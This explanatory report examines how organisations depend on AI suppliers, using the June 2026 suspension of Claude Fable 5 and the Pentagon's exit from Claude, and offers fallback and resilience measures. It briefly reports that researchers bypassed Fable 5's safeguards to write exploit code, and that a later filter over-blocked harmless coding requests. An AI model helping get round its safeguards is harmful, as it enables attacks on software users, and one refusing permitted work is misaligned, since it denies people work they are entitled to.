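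Just Security replies that a product built to create dependence can harm adults too, even if it never mentions self-harm. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 和 汪 (2026) propose that China consider users' mental state as well as their age when deciding who needs special protection. This could help a depressed 40-year-old whom the present categories overlook. But it would also require companion services to judge their users' mental health, which many people would reasonably reject.

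A better rule for adults would protect their ability to leave. China already requires companies to provide an easy exit, let users copy and delete their conversations, and announce closures. Other countries could adopt these duties, with a longer notice period than Doubao's users received, and still let adults keep virtual partners.

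## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models: dependence on a supplier

Organisations also need to be able to leave an AI service, sometimes with almost no warning. Late on Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had about an hour and a half to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

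### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the more restricted version, had been generally available since 9 June. Only a small number of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could do the same.

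The White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that the company's chief executive had declined (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). Customers had no part in this dispute and probably didn't know about it.

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8, its previous flagship. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

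Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse than before. Even a company that had waited for Fable 5 to return therefore had to test its work again.

### What businesses lost

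The documented cases are milder than NDTV's description of thousands of businesses and countless automated workflows coming to a sudden stop. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* quotes Suvrankar Datta of Ashoka University, whose team dropped a plan to test Fable 5 on medical questions and went back to Opus 4.8. Aryan Grover, who runs a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, feared that American competitors would get the better model back first, as did happen with Mythos 5.

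The web company Vercel had to suspend Fable 5 on its gateway, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Vercel said in a notice, quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, that it did not know if or when access would return. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders had signed an open letter arguing that the suspension hurt defenders. Their argument is more plausible for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because Fable 5's safeguards already blocked many requests to look for vulnerabilities.

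In these cases, the disruption forced people to change plans or interrupt their work. It doesn't show dependence, because they could carry on with a slightly older model. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes an executive as saying that hundreds of millions of people had been using the technology, some of them in live products. It also reports that Indian developers had only recently begun experimenting with the models. Three days is too short a time for most companies to build anything important around a model, or for their staff to forget how to work without it.

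Some companies may have been more exposed than they realised. Legal advice published by Mondaq mentions software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. A company with such software could have been using Fable 5 to answer customers by 12 June without anyone having chosen it.

### The Pentagon's seven months

The US military had been using Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 Claude was the only advanced AI model approved for classified networks. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The United States attacked Iran the next day, using Claude to support its operations.

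*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's leaders had discovered their dependence. After an American raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a military contractor, whether the operation had used Claude, a question Anthropic called routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wondered what would happen if the software refused to work during the next operation, and realised that the department had no alternative.

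A Pentagon memo of 6 March confirmed a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's AI technology. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the memo allowed exemptions only for critical missions with "no viable alternative". Eleven days later, the Pentagon's AI chief said that it would take more than a month even to start replacing Claude in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

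Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes some of the difficulties of replacing Claude. Maven, the Palantir system that analysts use to study intelligence and identify targets, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel, and developers faced losing agents they had built. The head of one military contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

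Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all the Maven work, which he said had moved months earlier. On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than a month late. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, who attributed the delay to how deeply Claude was built into Maven.

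The 220 days reflect more than technical difficulty. Some staff deliberately delayed because they were using Claude to build new workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. A war is also a bad time to change software. But the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared replacements. If it had lost Claude in 90 minutes, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5, the operations in Iran could have suffered badly.

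As the ban began, the aerospace company Lockheed Martin predicted that the same order would cause it little trouble and said that no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models (KIOS, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

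The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the legal dispute continues. A California judge ruled against one designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September. Under the appeals court's ruling, a supplier's limits on how its product is used can count as a risk even if the supplier has no hostile intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

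Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain. His statement is narrower than the October announcement and doesn't rule out other uses.

### How organisations become dependent

An organisation usually becomes dependent on a supplier through many small, individually reasonable decisions. A developer writes the name of one model into a program because that is the quickest way to get it working. Two years later the company may have hundreds of such programs and no list of them.

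Prompts also make it harder for the company to switch models. Staff revise them until one model gives the answers they want, so the prompts come to reflect that model's weaknesses. Another model may follow the same instructions incorrectly or return its answer in a format that the next program can't process.

Staff also adapt to the model they use. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. These people know which answers to double-check and how to phrase a request, and some of this knowledge is useless with a different model. Some staff may also like the old model, as GPT-4o's users did.

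Meanwhile, the alternatives disappear or never develop. Staff may lose the skill to do the work without AI, as some doctors in the Polish clinics may have. Other suppliers have little reason to seek approval to serve a customer who isn't buying. Michael said that Anthropic had become deeply embedded in the Pentagon partly because its competitors had done less to place engineers with customers.

Cloud companies add a dependence that is harder to see. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude and also run other software for their customers. A company that buys models from two developers may still rely on the same data centre or gateway for both.

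The supplier's monthly bill doesn't show how long switching to another model would take. Suppose a company has 40 workflows built on one model, and each would take an engineer two days to adapt and test on another. Four engineers would need 20 working days to move them all. If the company added another 40 workflows, the move would take 40 working days, but nobody would be warned of the increase.

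### Four measures of dependence on a supplier

An organization can more easily estimate the time and cost of replacing a system if it looks separately at what stops working, how long that takes to restore, how well the substitute works, and how much else it relies on the same supplier for. The table applies these measures to the Pentagon.

| Measure | How to find it | The Pentagon in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
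| Functions that stop without the model | Switch it off and record what no longer works | Staff did some data searches in Excel, and developers lost Claude Code |
| Time to restore them | For each function, count the hours or days until it works acceptably | 220 days to report a complete exit, with no published times for separate functions |
| Quality on the substitute | Give both models the same past tasks and compare the results | No published test |
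| Share of critical work with one supplier | List the critical functions that use AI, and count those that need this supplier | On classified networks, everything that used an advanced model, until early 2026 |

Opinions are a poor substitute for the missing quality test. Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and that xAI's Grok was faster than both. In the Reuters report that Air Force Times published in March, a contractor had said that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had a reason to make the change sound successful, and the contractor disliked having to make it. They also spoke six months apart, and the models had changed in that time.

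A proper test needs a large sample. Suppose a support centre gives 1,000 past enquiries to both models, and its usual model answers 92% acceptably and the substitute 88%. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.6. If the centre handles 5,000 enquiries a week, it should expect between 70 and 330 extra poor answers weekly on the substitute. It should repeat the test after rewriting its prompts for the substitute, because the first test measures only how the substitute would do on the day of the switch.

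The last measure can also mislead. A company might buy a coding assistant, a customer service program and a document search tool from three different firms without knowing that all three run on Claude. It has three suppliers but would lose all three tools if Claude went down. The company has to ask each firm which model its product uses and whether the product can run on another.

### Two suppliers with a shared fault

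Adding a second supplier helps less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose two AI services are each available 99.5% of the time, so each is down for about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

But some faults stop both. Let u be the share of time each service is down, and s the share of time when a shared fault stops them together. If all other failures are independent, the share of time when both are down is

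s + (u − s)² / (1 − s)

If s is 0.2%, the shared fault alone stops both services for 17.5 hours a year, and coincidental failures add about five minutes. The second supplier still cuts the 44 hours of downtime by more than half, but what remains is 80 times what the company would expect if it assumed independent failures. To reduce it further, the company has to find out what the two services share, because a third supplier in the same data centre would hardly help.

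Switching also takes time. If the 44 hours consist of six outages and staff need four hours each time to notice the problem, change the settings and check the results, the company loses 24 hours a year even if the second service never fails. A 15-minute switch would reduce that loss to an hour and a half.

Availability figures mostly reflect ordinary technical faults, which engineers repair within hours, so a supplier's past record is little help in estimating the chance of a suspension like that of Fable 5. That suspension lasted 19 days, about as much downtime as a service with 99.5% availability would have in ten years.

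### Choosing and testing a fallback

After the June suspension, Forrester's *Total Recall* recommended an inventory of every workflow tied to a single model, software that can redirect work to another supplier, and fallbacks tested in advance. The inventory comes first, because a company can't redirect a program it has forgotten about. It should include models inside products bought from others and record which programs switch automatically to the newest version of a model.

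Which fallback a company needs depends on what goes wrong.

| Fallback | One model withdrawn | Break with the supplier | Order affecting several US developers | Cloud failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Works | Fails | May fail | Probably fails |
| Model from another US developer | Works | Works | May fail | Fails if both use the same cloud |
| Another developer's model on the company's own computers | Works | Works | Probably works | Works |
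| Trained staff | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Opus 4.8 was enough for Datta's team in June, but it would not have helped the Pentagon, which had to stop using all of Anthropic's models. One government can restrict several suppliers at once, so Forrester is only partly right that the real problem is reliance on a single supplier rather than government oversight. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Forrester's own advice includes running models locally and looking for suppliers in other regions.

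Software that redirects work between models makes switching faster, but if every request passes through it, its failure cuts off access to all of them. To guard against this, a company can keep a direct connection to at least one model for its most important work.

A company also needs permission to use a fallback model. Advice published by Mondaq is that companies should check customer contracts, data-handling rules and validation requirements before sending work to another model. A hospital that has approved only one model for summarising patient records can't safely switch to another at short notice. Testing and approving both in advance would make the switch routine.

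Trained staff can take over in all four situations, but they usually handle a much lower volume. If AI processes 1,000 insurance claims a day and the staff can handle 150 by hand, the plan has to specify which 150 they take first. The staff also have to practise, and they need forms and databases that they can use without the AI system.

The best way to test a fallback is probably to use it continuously for a small share of real work, perhaps 5%. Staff then get used to its answers, and somebody notices when an update breaks a prompt. An annual exercise is cheaper but can miss changes made since the last one. Either way, the company should occasionally move everything to the fallback for a few hours, because a service that can handle 5% of the work may not be able to handle all of it.

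An exit plan is for leaving a supplier permanently. It lists who will move each function, in what order, and what data and prompts they need. Contracts can help by giving the customer notice before a model retires, a period of continued service after the contract ends, and the right to know which models a product uses. But a contract could not have kept Fable 5 available under the government order, though it can allocate the cost of such an order, for example through refunds.

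### What financial firms have to do

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to take many of these precautions. It covers technology services in general, which normally includes an AI model that a bank rents over the internet. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers.

The stricter duties apply to services that support critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Before signing a contract for such a service, the firm must consider how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it already relies on that supplier too heavily, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. It must have a documented and tested exit plan, and the contract must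 provide for a transition period. Firms must also test their continuity plans at least once a year.

A bank that followed these rules would have known by the evening of 12 June which critical functions used Fable 5 and what to use instead. But the required transition period would not have helped, for the same reason other contract terms would not have.

The Act also lets European supervisors oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial sector as a whole. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can therefore examine some of the infrastructure the models run on, but they have no such direct power over those two developers. Even with that power, supervisors could not have reversed an American export order.

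Other authorities have raised the same concern. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that reliance on a small number of AI providers could threaten the financial system if one failed and firms could not quickly move to another. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, recommended in October 2025 that authorities monitor this concentration more closely. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee urged the government to use its existing power to bring important AI and cloud providers under direct financial supervision. After the June suspension, Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* argued that the boards of regulated firms should discuss their reliance on a few American companies much more seriously.

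If every bank names the same second supplier in its exit plan, that supplier may be overwhelmed when the first one fails. A regulator with all the registers can see this problem even though an individual bank can't, and it could ask the most popular substitutes how many new customers they could take on within a day.

### What a second supplier costs

A company with two suppliers pays for two contracts, two security reviews and two sets of prompts. It may lose a volume discount, and it has to trust a second company with its data. If it uses both models for live work, they may give different results to two customers with identical claims.

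In the availability example, adding a second supplier that shares a fault with the first cuts downtime by about 26 hours a year, not counting the time it takes to switch. If keeping the second supplier costs $60,000 a year, it pays for itself when an hour of downtime costs more than about $2,300. A company that wrongly assumed the two suppliers fail independently would expect to save almost 44 hours a year and would put the threshold at about $1,400.

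Rare, long suspensions strengthen the case for a second supplier. If there is a 2% chance each year of losing the first supplier for 19 days while the second keeps working, the second prevents another nine hours of downtime a year on average, and the threshold falls to about $1,700. The average also understates the benefit to a company that could survive many short outages but not 19 days without its main product.

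Few companies need a second supplier for every use of AI. A firm that uses AI to draft internal memos can wait until the model is available again. If it also uses AI to detect fraudulent payments, it can pay for a tested substitute for that function alone, which costs less than duplicating all its AI services.
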